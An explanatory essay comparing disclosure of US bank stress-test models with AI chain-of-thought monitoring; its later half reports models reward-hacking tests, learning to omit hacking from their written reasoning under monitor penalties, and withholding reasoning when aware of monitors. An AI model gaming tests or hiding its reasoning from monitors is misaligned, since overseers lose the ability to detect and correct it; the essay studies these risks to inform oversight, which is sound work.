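In early 2009, investors couldn't tell which American banks would survive the financial crisis, so they distrusted nearly all of them. The government responded by stress testing the 19 biggest bank holding companies, those with over $100 billion in assets according to Third Way's *Banking Crash Tests*. Regulators told ten of the 19 to raise a combined $75 billion and published every bank's results.

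In the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2017), officials concluded that publishing each bank's losses had been stabilising and had won the confidence of the public and the markets. Many analysts had warned that it would be destabilising. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed in 2009, later called the test "one of the critical turning points in the crisis", according to Philstar's *Bernanke notes stress tests show stronger banks* (2013).

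We can't infer much from this about publishing models. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), regulators disclosed the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results in 2009, which is far less than publishing the equations. The Treasury had also promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately, which gave investors another reason to calm down. The banks had also made their loans before anyone planned the test. In Dogra and Rhee's model, publication can't make banks more alike once they have chosen their projects, which was roughly the situation in 2009. When tests are annual, however, banks can prepare for the next one.

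### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier test had gone much worse. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them against default. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), tied their capital requirements to a public stress test. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) write in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that the "complex and fully disclosed" test "failed spectacularly".

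Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined how OFHEO modelled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO never changed the model's structure or parameters while the rule was in force, and that the house prices in the test scenario were not dire enough.

A small difference in the scenario can matter a lot. Suppose a buyer borrows 80 to buy a house worth 100. If prices fall by 10%, a buyer who loses a job can still sell the house for 90 and repay the loan. If prices fall by 30%, the house sells for only 70, and the lender may lose the other 10. A test that stops at 10% would miss this loss. Fixed parameters also cause errors, because if lenders begin to accept riskier borrowers, a model fitted to older loans will keep predicting the old default rate.

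Neither problem required the companies to read the model. A secret test with the same parameters and house prices would have missed the same losses on the same mortgages. Publication could still have made things worse if the companies bought mortgages whose risk the model understated, or if OFHEO found a published rule hard to revise. The second possibility is plausible, but we can't infer why nobody changed a parameter just from the fact that it stayed the same.

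People have since used the OFHEO case to support different claims. When the Fed asked for public comment on disclosing its own models, one commenter cited a study of the OFHEO test as evidence that full disclosure had made the test ineffective. The Fed now cites the 2015 paper for its example of a stale model, which is closer to what Frame and colleagues found.

The case is also poor evidence about convergence. Both companies were in the mortgage business by law, so a housing crash would have hurt them both however OFHEO had tested them. But the case does weaken one argument for openness, that outsiders will spot a model's errors and the supervisor will then fix them. Although OFHEO's model was public, OFHEO did not change it.

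### Bernanke's warning and the 2019 compromise

By 2013, the Fed tested large banks every year and could reject their plans to pay dividends or buy back shares. That March it rejected the plans of Ally and BB&T. Bankers complained that the Fed kept its models in a "black box". Bernanke replied in *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), a speech to a conference in Georgia. According to American Banker's *Bernanke defends confidentiality of stress test calculations*, he said the Fed should keep its models confidential to avoid a "model monoculture" that would be "susceptible to a single, common failure".

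Suppose that the Fed's model and a bank's own model each miss a given danger one time in five. Both miss it one time in 25 if their errors are independent, but one time in five if the bank copies the Fed's model. Real models already miss some of the same dangers because they rely on much of the same history, so copying would raise the chance of both missing a danger by less than this example suggests.

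In its 2017 proposal, the Federal Reserve accepted the argument against fully publishing its stress-test models. It warned that full publication could lead banks to game the tests, hold more correlated assets, and rely on similar models, so it proposed to publish only some information about the models.

The Fed's corporate loan model, for example, multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan that the bank would then lose and by the amount outstanding. In the Fed's example, a 1% chance of default, a 20% loss and a balance of $1 million give an expected loss of $2,000. The Fed proposed to publish some of the equations, a list of key variables, and the range of loss rates for eight groups of loans, sorted by factors such as credit rating and whether the borrower had pledged collateral. It would also publish the model's results for some hypothetical portfolios.

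Now suppose the model ignores whether a borrower depends on a single customer, and that borrowers who do are three times as likely to default. The true expected loss on such a loan is $6,000, but the test counts only $2,000. A bank might suspect this omission from the list of key variables. With all the equations and coefficients, the bank and its rivals could confirm it and calculate how much capital they would save on each loan.

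| | What banks could see of the Fed's models |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | General descriptions in an appendix to the results |
| From 2019 | Some equations, key variables, loss rates for groups of loans, hypothetical portfolios |
| From October 2025 | Equations, variables and coefficients, with the reasons for choosing them |

The Fed received only twelve comment letters, which disagreed about how much it should disclose. It adopted the compromise, explaining that disclosing every detail "could make the financial system at large more vulnerable" (Federal Register, 2019). The first loss rates it published covered corporate loans and credit cards, which together made up about half of projected loan losses in the previous year's test (Federal Reserve, 2019).

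### How the Fed changed its position

In 2020, the Fed tied the test directly to capital requirements. It takes a bank's capital ratio at the start of the test, subtracts the lowest ratio the model projects during the crisis, and adds a year of planned dividends. The bank has to hold the total, called the stress capital buffer, on top of its minimum. For example, a bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3%. These are percentages of risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a change in the model reduces the lowest projected ratio by 0.4 points, the bank needs another $4 billion of capital.

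This strengthens both sides' arguments. It seems unfair to demand $4 billion based on a calculation the bank can't check. But a bank that can save $4 billion by finding a weakness in the model has a strong reason to look for one.

On December 23, 2024, the Fed said it would seek comment on its models and scenarios. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, said that it and other business groups were suing. They complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified results (Hintze, 2026). In a joint motion to pause the case, the Fed said it intended to disclose the models and invite comment on scenarios and major model changes (PwC, *Our Take*, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change but regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes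 Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

The Fed published the models on October 24, 2025, when it asked for comments on its proposal. Barr objected to the timing because the Fed can't take back the details if commenters persuade it that disclosure was a mistake. It could only replace the models.

### The Fed's own list of costs

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) still lists model monoculture as a cost in its economic analysis. It warns that the "resulting convergence of risk taking" could make the banking system more vulnerable, and cites Bernanke's 2013 speech in support. The Fed therefore still believed in the danger it had described in 2017, but now judged that the benefits were larger.

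It lists four benefits: a more credible test, better feedback on the models, easier planning for banks and better-informed investors. It doesn't quantify the benefits or the costs, so a reader can't check its conclusion that the benefits justify the costs.

Some of the evidence for the benefits of publishing the models concerns other kinds of disclosure. The studies showing that bank share prices react to stress tests are about the results, which the Fed already published. As an example of useful feedback, the Fed cites an article about an appeal that Goldman Sachs won in 2024, when banks could see only part of the models, so a bank may not need full publication to challenge its result. The Fed also cites a study of the European test that attributes the effect on banks' risk-taking more to close scrutiny by supervisors than to disclosure. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from supervisors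 seeing more of the banks.

The argument about planning is stronger. If a bank knows how much capital a new type of loan will require, it may be more willing to lend, which would ease the underinvestment in Leitner and Williams's model.

The Fed also tried to limit gaming. It proposed to test banks' balance sheets as they stood on September 30 instead of December 31, and to publish the scenario for comment only after that date. Banks could then read the scenario but couldn't change the balance sheet it would apply to, though the data would be three months older. The earlier date would keep banks from gaming the scenario, which changes every year, but not the models, which may stay much the same from one year to the next. A bank that learns in October how the Fed treats a certain kind of loan can hold more of those loans by the following September.

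Under the same proposal, the Fed would routinely see less of how banks do their own modelling. Banks currently have to document the methods behind the projections they submit. The Fed wanted to drop that requirement because supervisors no longer needed most of the material and could ask for it when they did. But these documents are one of the places where a supervisor could notice that banks' models were becoming more like the Fed's.

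### Barr's objections

Barr's dissent from the proposal objects both to publishing the models and to changing them. The Fed revised several of its models as it published them, and Barr's best-known figure is an estimate of the effect of those revisions. He calculated that using the new credit, market and operational risk models in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital. The estimate would be the same if the Fed had changed the models without publishing them.

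The $115 billion estimate also leaves out the Fed's revision of its model of banks' income before losses, which the Fed presented as largely offsetting the other revisions. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new income model relies on banks' own estimates and so gives them a reason to be optimistic. That worry is reasonable, but $115 billion is an estimate of what happens if the offset disappears completely.

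Barr's objections to publication are harder to measure. He expects the comment process to make the model steadily more lenient, because banks will complain about the parts that are too harsh and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient. Suppose a model contains five errors that each overstate losses by 0.1 points and five that each understate them by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. If banks report the first five and the Fed corrects them, each correction removes an error, but the model as a whole now understates losses by half a point. Every bank that holds the affected assets would then have too little capital at the same time.

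Public interest groups and academics, as well as banks, commented on the 2017 proposal, and they can point out where the model is too lenient. But a bank with billions of dollars at stake can afford to examine 21 component models more closely than a university department can.

Barr also thinks the test will stagnate, since the Fed will have to publish each major change and answer comments before using it. The Fed concedes this point and expects that tests of new or emerging threats may take significantly longer to introduce. In February 2026 it voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented and called this freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze was a drawback of the new process, but a delay while the Fed introduces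 that process is weak evidence that later changes will be equally slow.

Barr points out that the test doesn't include the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once. It assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays unchanged throughout the crisis, so no bank sells assets and pushes down the prices of what the others own. Barr argues that the Fed has to choose cautious assumptions elsewhere to make up for this. If publication made banks more alike, contagion would matter more, and the published test would still not measure it.

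The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, with only Barr voting against. According to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, it will seek comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, describes the rules as broadly the same as the 2025 proposals. Bowman argued that an open and risk-sensitive test keeps banks resilient and better assures the public that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association replied to critics that they expect public participation to make the test more accurate, and predictability to help banks plan their capital more prudently.

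These replies answer the complaint that openness makes the test worse for a single bank, but they don't address correlation. A model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors become more dangerous, because every bank now knows where they are.

The averaging rule, which takes effect in 2028, addresses part of the banks' complaint without revealing anything. The Fed expects the reforms to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half, and a simple calculation gives the same figure for averaging alone. If a bank's results in three successive years are a, b and c, its requirement would normally change by c − b in the third year. With averaging, it changes from (a + b)/2 to (b + c)/2, a change of (c − a)/2. If the results vary randomly around a steady level, c − a is typically as large as c − b, so averaging halves the change. The drawback is that when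 a bank actually becomes riskier, its requirement rises by only half the necessary amount in the first year.

### Hedges that work only in the test

A bank can game a stress test without knowing the supervisor's equations. If it can guess the scenario, it can buy insurance against it. Traders call this insurance a macro hedge when it pays out on a broad market move, such as a crash in share prices, rather than covering the particular assets the bank owns.

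Suppose a stress test assumes that shares fall by half, which would cause a bank's trading positions to lose $5 billion. The bank buys options that pay $3 billion only if shares fall by more than 45%. The options are cheap because such a large fall is rare, and they reduce the bank's loss in the test to $2 billion. If shares then fall by 40% in a real crisis, the options pay nothing and the bank loses about $4 billion. If ten banks have bought the same options, the supervisor has underestimated the losses of all ten.

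American banks faced such accusations in the late 2010s, when the Fed still kept most details of its models secret. In its 2025 notice, the Fed cites a 2019 Risk.net article on how banks game the tests and a 2020 study of banks' behaviour around them as support for the claim that banks temporarily cut exposures that the tests penalise. Barr fears that banks will use more hedges that they couldn't realistically maintain during a crisis.

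The Fed tests banks with large trading businesses by applying a sudden market shock to the positions they held on one particular day, and its main defence is to make that day harder to guess. Under the old rules, the day fell within a five-month window, which the Fed proposed to widen to a full year. If the Fed picked the day at random, a hedge held for one month would have a 20% chance of covering it with the five-month window and about an 8% chance with the full year. 鲍 reports that under the final rules these banks will also face two different market shocks each year, and that the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. Options that pay out when shares crash would then be of little use if the other shock were a sharp rise in interest rates.

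Another part of the proposal may have the opposite effect. The Fed planned to cut the market prices and rates for which it publishes a shock from more than 20,000 to about 2,300, because many hardly mattered. A simpler shock is easier for the public to understand, but it also makes the test treat more positions as identical, so a bank can hold the riskier ones without needing more capital.

### What anyone has measured

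The best evidence that American stress tests make banks more alike is still the work of Bräuning and Fillat. They published an early version in 2019, the year the Fed first released detailed loss rates and six years before it released the full models, so the convergence they found happened while the models were still mostly secret.

This finding undermines the idea that secrecy keeps banks different. Banks could still copy rivals with good published results, and they dealt with the same supervisor every year and could learn which loans it disliked. The study is evidence about a common test with serious consequences and published results, but it can't support the claim that publishing models causes convergence, because the models hadn't been published yet.

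Even that narrower conclusion is uncertain. After the crisis, the same large banks also faced new capital rules, with extra requirements for the most important among them, and any of these might have pushed them toward the same loans. The European results don't rule out these explanations, because the European and American tests differ in their stakes as well as their models.

Full publication might also change which assets banks converge on. A bank that copies a successful rival gets a portfolio that did well in the test, possibly because it really was safer, whereas a bank that reads the coefficients can go straight to the assets whose risks the model underestimates. Portfolios could be equally similar within a group of copying banks and a group of coefficient-reading banks, even if only the second group was heavily exposed to something the supervisor had missed. A study that measured only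 similarity wouldn't detect the difference.

It is too early to observe any convergence caused by the 2025 publication. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the 2026 test kept the methods published in June 2025 while the public commented on the new models. The Federal Reserve (2026) expected to set capital buffers in 2027 with models that reflect those comments. Banks have been able to read the models since October 2025, but large loan books change slowly, and a shared weakness would become obvious only in a crisis that tested it.

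The 2026 results are at most suggestive of gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since the 2020 reform. Banks had seen a draft of the scenario in October 2025, about two months before the date of the balance sheets the Fed used. The Board didn't vote to freeze the capital buffers until February, so in December banks might still have expected the results to count, and some may have adjusted their positions. But a mild scenario or stronger banks could also explain the result without any gaming, and Barr had already described the draft scenario as one of the milder ones.

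The banks then reportedly paid out a record amount to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Barr had predicted that banks would hold less spare capital once the test became more routine. The payouts fit that prediction, but high profits could also explain them.

Researchers could use the Fed's earlier, partial disclosure to study whether publishing models makes banks more alike. The Fed released loss rates for corporate loans and credit cards in 2019 and planned to add two more models in 2020. If publication has this effect, banks' corporate and credit card loans should have started to converge before their other loans did. But the pandemic disrupted every kind of lending in early 2020, so there is only about a year of usable data.

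The obvious way to study the effect of the 2025 publication is to compare banks just above the test's $100 billion threshold with banks just below it. Both groups can read the models, but only the larger banks gain by adapting to them. However, the Fed has been revising several other capital rules at the same time, and some of those also apply only to large banks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

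A more direct sign of trouble would be tested banks moving together into assets for which the Fed's model predicts smaller losses than their own models do. The Fed can check for this because the largest banks still have to run their own stress tests. But if the banks replace their own models with copies of the Fed's, the two sets of predictions will match, and the Fed will lose this warning sign just when the banks have all come to rely on the same model.

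## Does overseeing an AI model's written reasoning make it less informative?

A bank supervisor can see that a bank made a loan but has to guess at the reasons. AI developers often have more evidence, because many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. The developer can read this text, or have another AI model read it, for signs that the model is about to cheat or do harm. But if the developer then rewards the model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better, and the developer would learn less from reading it.

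*Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from the evidence it leaves. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, measures it by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad behaviour and leaves alone 95% of the good scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it catches all the bad behaviour but leaves none of the good alone.

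### Why written reasoning can reveal a plan

The best-known case for reading a model's reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations. They argue that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

This follows from the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading models use. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer passes information up through a stack of layers. Information can get back to the bottom of the stack only through the text, which the model reads again before it produces the next token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can then do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down, so a calculation with 1,000 steps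 in a row needs at least ten tokens. A plan to sabotage a project without anyone noticing probably needs many steps in a row.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in a test have often said so plainly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Developers usually reward only the final answer during this kind of training, so the reasoning can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer.

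None of this makes the chain of thought a faithful record. A model can do part of the work in its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, and write down only the harmless part. It could also come to use words in ways people can't follow. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, adds that reasoning can help with a forbidden task without mentioning it. Similarly, a revolutionary who knows the police read her notebook can still write train times in it.

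An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues call for such monitoring as one safeguard among several, and warn that a chain of thought with no signs of trouble is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

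### Reading alone

An overseer can do at least three things with a model's chain of thought: read it, train the model on a judgement of it, or use that judgement to decide which model to release. People often say that "monitoring" makes the chain of thought less informative without distinguishing between these uses.

A monitor that only reads a copy of a model's reasoning does not change what the model is likely to write. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and on the text in front of it, and reading the copy changes neither. A banker who suspects that a supervisor is reading her email may start to write differently, but a model can't react to a reader unless its prompt or training changes.

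A model can react to being told about a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested how well 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks paired a benchmark problem with one such instruction. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and they often noted in their reasoning that they were failing but kept failing. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance slightly.

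A model's written reasoning can become less informative because of what the model knows about its overseer, rather than what the overseer can see. This effect was small in March but may grow. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra has much more control over its reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models, and sometimes leaves less in it to read when it knows about a monitor. Monitors that see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still work reliably.

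An overseer who steps in during a task also reveals information about the monitoring. If a monitor blocks an action, the agent can see the block and may try another route. Published accounts of how people monitor models may end up in later models' training data.

### Training on a judgement of the reasoning

Training is different because it changes the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model to write code and gives it 10 points whenever the code passes a set of tests. The model can do the work honestly or take a shortcut that fools the tests. A monitor reads the reasoning, and the developer takes away 8 points if the monitor flags it. (These numbers are invented.)

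| | Passes the tests | Flagged by the monitor | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut, written out | 90% | 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 80% | 10% | 8 | 7.2 |

Without the penalty, training favours the shortcut that the model writes out, so the developer can read about the cheating. Adding the penalty makes training favour the shortcut that the model doesn't mention, so the model still cheats but the developer loses most of the evidence.

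The outcome depends on how well the model can take the shortcut without writing about it. If the unmentioned shortcut passed the tests only 40% of the time, it would earn 3.2 points, less than honest work, and the penalty would have the effect the developer wanted. Above a pass rate of 68%, the unmentioned shortcut would earn more than honest work. A penalty that made one model honest could therefore teach its more capable successor to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

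The model doesn't have to work any of this out, as long as it sometimes takes the shortcut without mentioning it.

### Choosing which model to release

A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to choose between models. Suppose the developer has 100 candidate models. Sixty are honest, 30 cheat and write about it in their reasoning, and 10 cheat without writing about it. The monitor flags 27 of the 30 that write about it and none of the others, and the developer discards those 27.

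This leaves 73 versions, of which 13 cheat. The share of versions that cheat has fallen from 40% to 18%, but 10 of the 13 never mention their cheating, so the share of cheaters that stay silent has risen from 25% to 77%. A second round with the same monitor would find almost nothing, despite the remaining cheating.

The reasoning became less informative because the developer had already acted on the information in it, even though no individual model changed. This loss may be acceptable if it happens once and the developer remembers it. It is worse if the developer keeps using the same monitor as evidence that the remaining models are safe, or builds the next generation from them.

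Korbak and colleagues describe a milder form of the same process. A developer reads a model's reasoning, sees that the model exploited a flaw in the training tests, and fixes the flaw. Nobody penalises the reasoning, but over many training runs, the remaining flaws are increasingly those that models exploit without writing about them. It would be odd to leave known flaws in place for this reason, but a developer should expect the monitor to find fewer flaws over time even if the rate of cheating stops falling.

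### An accidental penalty at Google

Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model during training for reasoning that a monitor judged suspicious, it continued to cheat but wrote less about its intentions. Korbak and colleagues cite this work when they warn that shaping the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions.

Google later found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The measurements are in Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the report at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

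Over that run, terms related to hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The words associated with hacking fell to 39% of their starting level while the signs of hacking rose to 126%. An overseer who relied on the old relation between the two would have underestimated the hacking by a factor of about three, an example of Goodhart's law.

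If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Hacking terms fell by 61%, so the model was probably also using fewer of these terms, or different ones, when it did mention a hack. A monitor that understood the text would have lost less of its ability to detect hacks than one that searched for keywords.

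The overseer also has less reason to trust reasoning that doesn't mention a hack. If the model hacks half the time and never mentions hacking when it works honestly, 10% of such reasoning would have come from hacks at the start of the run, and 27% by the end.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is better evidence than most of what economists have on bank disclosure, because the comparison separates the effect of grading the reasoning from the effects of training in general. However, it is one small run, which Google analysed afterwards rather than planned as an experiment. Even at the end of the run in which the grader saw the reasoning, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so the reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

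Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly committed not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models.

### Training that never looks at the reasoning

A developer that keeps that commitment may still affect the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Also, if people can see the reasoning when they rate answers, their ratings may partly reflect it. Training an automatic grader on those ratings could then pass the raters' preferences about reasoning on to the model, even if the grader only ever sees answers.

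The evidence for these arguments is mixed so far. In Google's comparison run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate when the grader couldn't see its reasoning, which suggests that any spillover there was small. In OpenAI's March study, a small open model's control over its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics problems.

By contrast, a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning.

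The two results may be compatible. Rewarding correct mathematics answers gives a model no practice in adjusting its style, because an answer is either right or wrong. Rewarding a model for pleasing a reader or following detailed instructions gives it a lot of that practice, and some of what it learns may carry over to its reasoning. If so, whether training only on outputs is safe depends largely on what the outputs are rewarded for.

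### Monitors that read activations

One response is to look inside the model instead of relying on text. An activation probe is a small program that estimates from a model's activations whether, for example, the model is trying to deceive someone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses such probes as its first layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally people.

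A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might catch a shortcut that the reasoning leaves out. But the argument about penalties also applies to probes. If a developer rewards a model for not triggering a probe, training can either remove the behaviour or change how the model represents it so that the probe no longer detects it. Selection can have the same effect, because a developer that releases only the versions that don't trigger the probe will also keep those whose bad behaviour it can't detect.

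Korbak and colleagues base their case for the chain of thought on a comparison with activations. Ordinary training leaves both largely unsupervised, so both can contain information that a model's outputs don't. If a developer starts grading them, both should lose some of that advantage.

Probes used in training may stay informative for longer than written reasoning does. A model can often drop a sentence from its reasoning with little effect on what it does, but it has to represent a shortcut somewhere to take it, so changing that representation could interfere with the behaviour. However, when a probe fails, nobody can read the activations and notice that something is missing. A developer that uses a probe in training would at least want to keep a different probe out of training to check the result.

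### Models that need to write less

Written reasoning can also become less informative when nobody puts pressure on it. If a model can do more in its activations, the argument that hard tasks require a model to write out its reasoning applies to less of its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues connect this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence for the same relation and asks all leading developers to publish their own evidence. Developers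 can't easily avoid this cause, since lowering perplexity is a large part of what they mean by making a better model.

AISI's tests of new models suggest that the change is already large. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Astra could solve competition problems without writing out steps, including problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could solve problems estimated to take a student about six minutes. In an earlier assessment quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI warned that Astra's result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

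The institute also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, and the tests don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

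People disagree about how much of this comes from capability alone. OpenAI attributes the drop in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and rules out direct pressure on the reasoning and changes in architecture. Astra does use a small amount of recurrent depth, which runs information through some of the same layers more than once. In the earlier example, a model that went through its 100 layers three times could do 300 steps before having to write anything. OpenAI believes the effect on Astra has been minimal.

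*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that something else must have contributed, because Astra falls well below the earlier trend. The commentary also notes that monitorability dropped most in tests where a model might have reason to hide its thinking, such as those involving destructive actions, and hardly at all in some others.

That pattern is consistent with a model that had learned to withhold information from its written reasoning, but, as the commentary acknowledges, it would also appear if those tests happened to need less written reasoning. Results from a single model can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to train several copies of one pretrained model with different rewards and compare what they write about the same misbehaviour. Google's accident came close to such a test on a small scale.

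For now, pretraining looks like the more general cause, because it affects every developer, including those that never grade the reasoning. But the causes interact. In the coding example, the penalty became harmful once the unmentioned shortcut passed the tests more than 68% of the time. Better pretraining moves a model toward that threshold, so a small accidental penalty will probably do more damage to future models than it would have done to 2025 models.

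### Training a model to be easier to read

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) presents evidence that some training on a model's reasoning can help, although the Google incident might suggest that developers should never do it. Bakker and Anwar reward a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They don't use a monitor, so the model gets no reward for looking harmless.

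Their measure is mutual information, which is how much the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. For a prompt X, reasoning C and output Y, it is

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | C, X),

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. If a model hacks half the time, a reader who sees only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will hack. If the reasoning always revealed the answer, it would be worth the full bit. With the shares of unmentioned hacks from Google's run, and assuming again that honest reasoning never mentions a hack, the reasoning would have been worth about 0.74 bits at the start and 0.43 at the end.

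Bakker and Anwar tested their method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: one had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped both monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become less informative.

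The result for the model that had trained against a monitor matters most here because it suggests that a developer can partly repair the damage from a penalty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also distinguishes missing information from two other failures. The reasoning may contain the relevant information in a form that people and other models can't easily understand, or it may be clear but the monitor still misjudges it. A reward for information most directly addresses missing information, but in principle a model could earn it by writing in a private code. The paper leaves open how well the gains would hold up after further training or in a model that adapts to avoid detection.

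Korbak and colleagues had already argued that a developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning if training on that reasoning made the model much better behaved. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. Using the results this way is also a form of selection, but it favours models whose reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehaviour, instead of those whose reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

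They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to the public. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company whose customers and lawyers read everything its models write would have a strong reason to train them to write blandly, which could leave the company knowing less about its own models.

Publishing the scores has proved less contentious than interpreting them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has since warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor, while safety researchers questioned how far OpenAI's own newest model could still be monitored. According to Constantin, under the EU's code of practice the monitorability report that the position paper asked for becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

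### How this compares with the banks

Part of the mechanism is the same as in finance. When a model is penalized for what the overseer sees in its reasoning, training teaches it to avoid the penalty, whereas people in finance anticipate the consequences and adjust. Leaving things out is an easy way for many models to satisfy the monitor, so their reasoning may well come to look alike.

The American banks in Bräuning and Fillat's study came to hold more similar loans, whereas models trained under a penalty come to write similar reasoning while their behaviour can remain as varied as before. The European banks that raised their capital ratios before a stress test are a closer match, since their portfolios became slightly less alike. Prat's analysts also resemble the models, because their employer learned nothing once they all made the flattering prediction. But their predictions were part of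 the work the employer was paying for, whereas a chain of thought can become bland without any change in the code the model delivers.

When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, the overseer stops fewer mistakes, so each model fails more often. This doesn't by itself make models fail at the same time. Suppose ten models each make a dangerous mistake in 5% of years, independently of one another, and a monitor catches 80% of the mistakes. Each model then fails in 1% of years. If the reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor catches only 40%, each model fails in 3% of years, three times as often. Five or more would still almost never fail in the same year, just as in the ten-firm example when the firms stayed independent.

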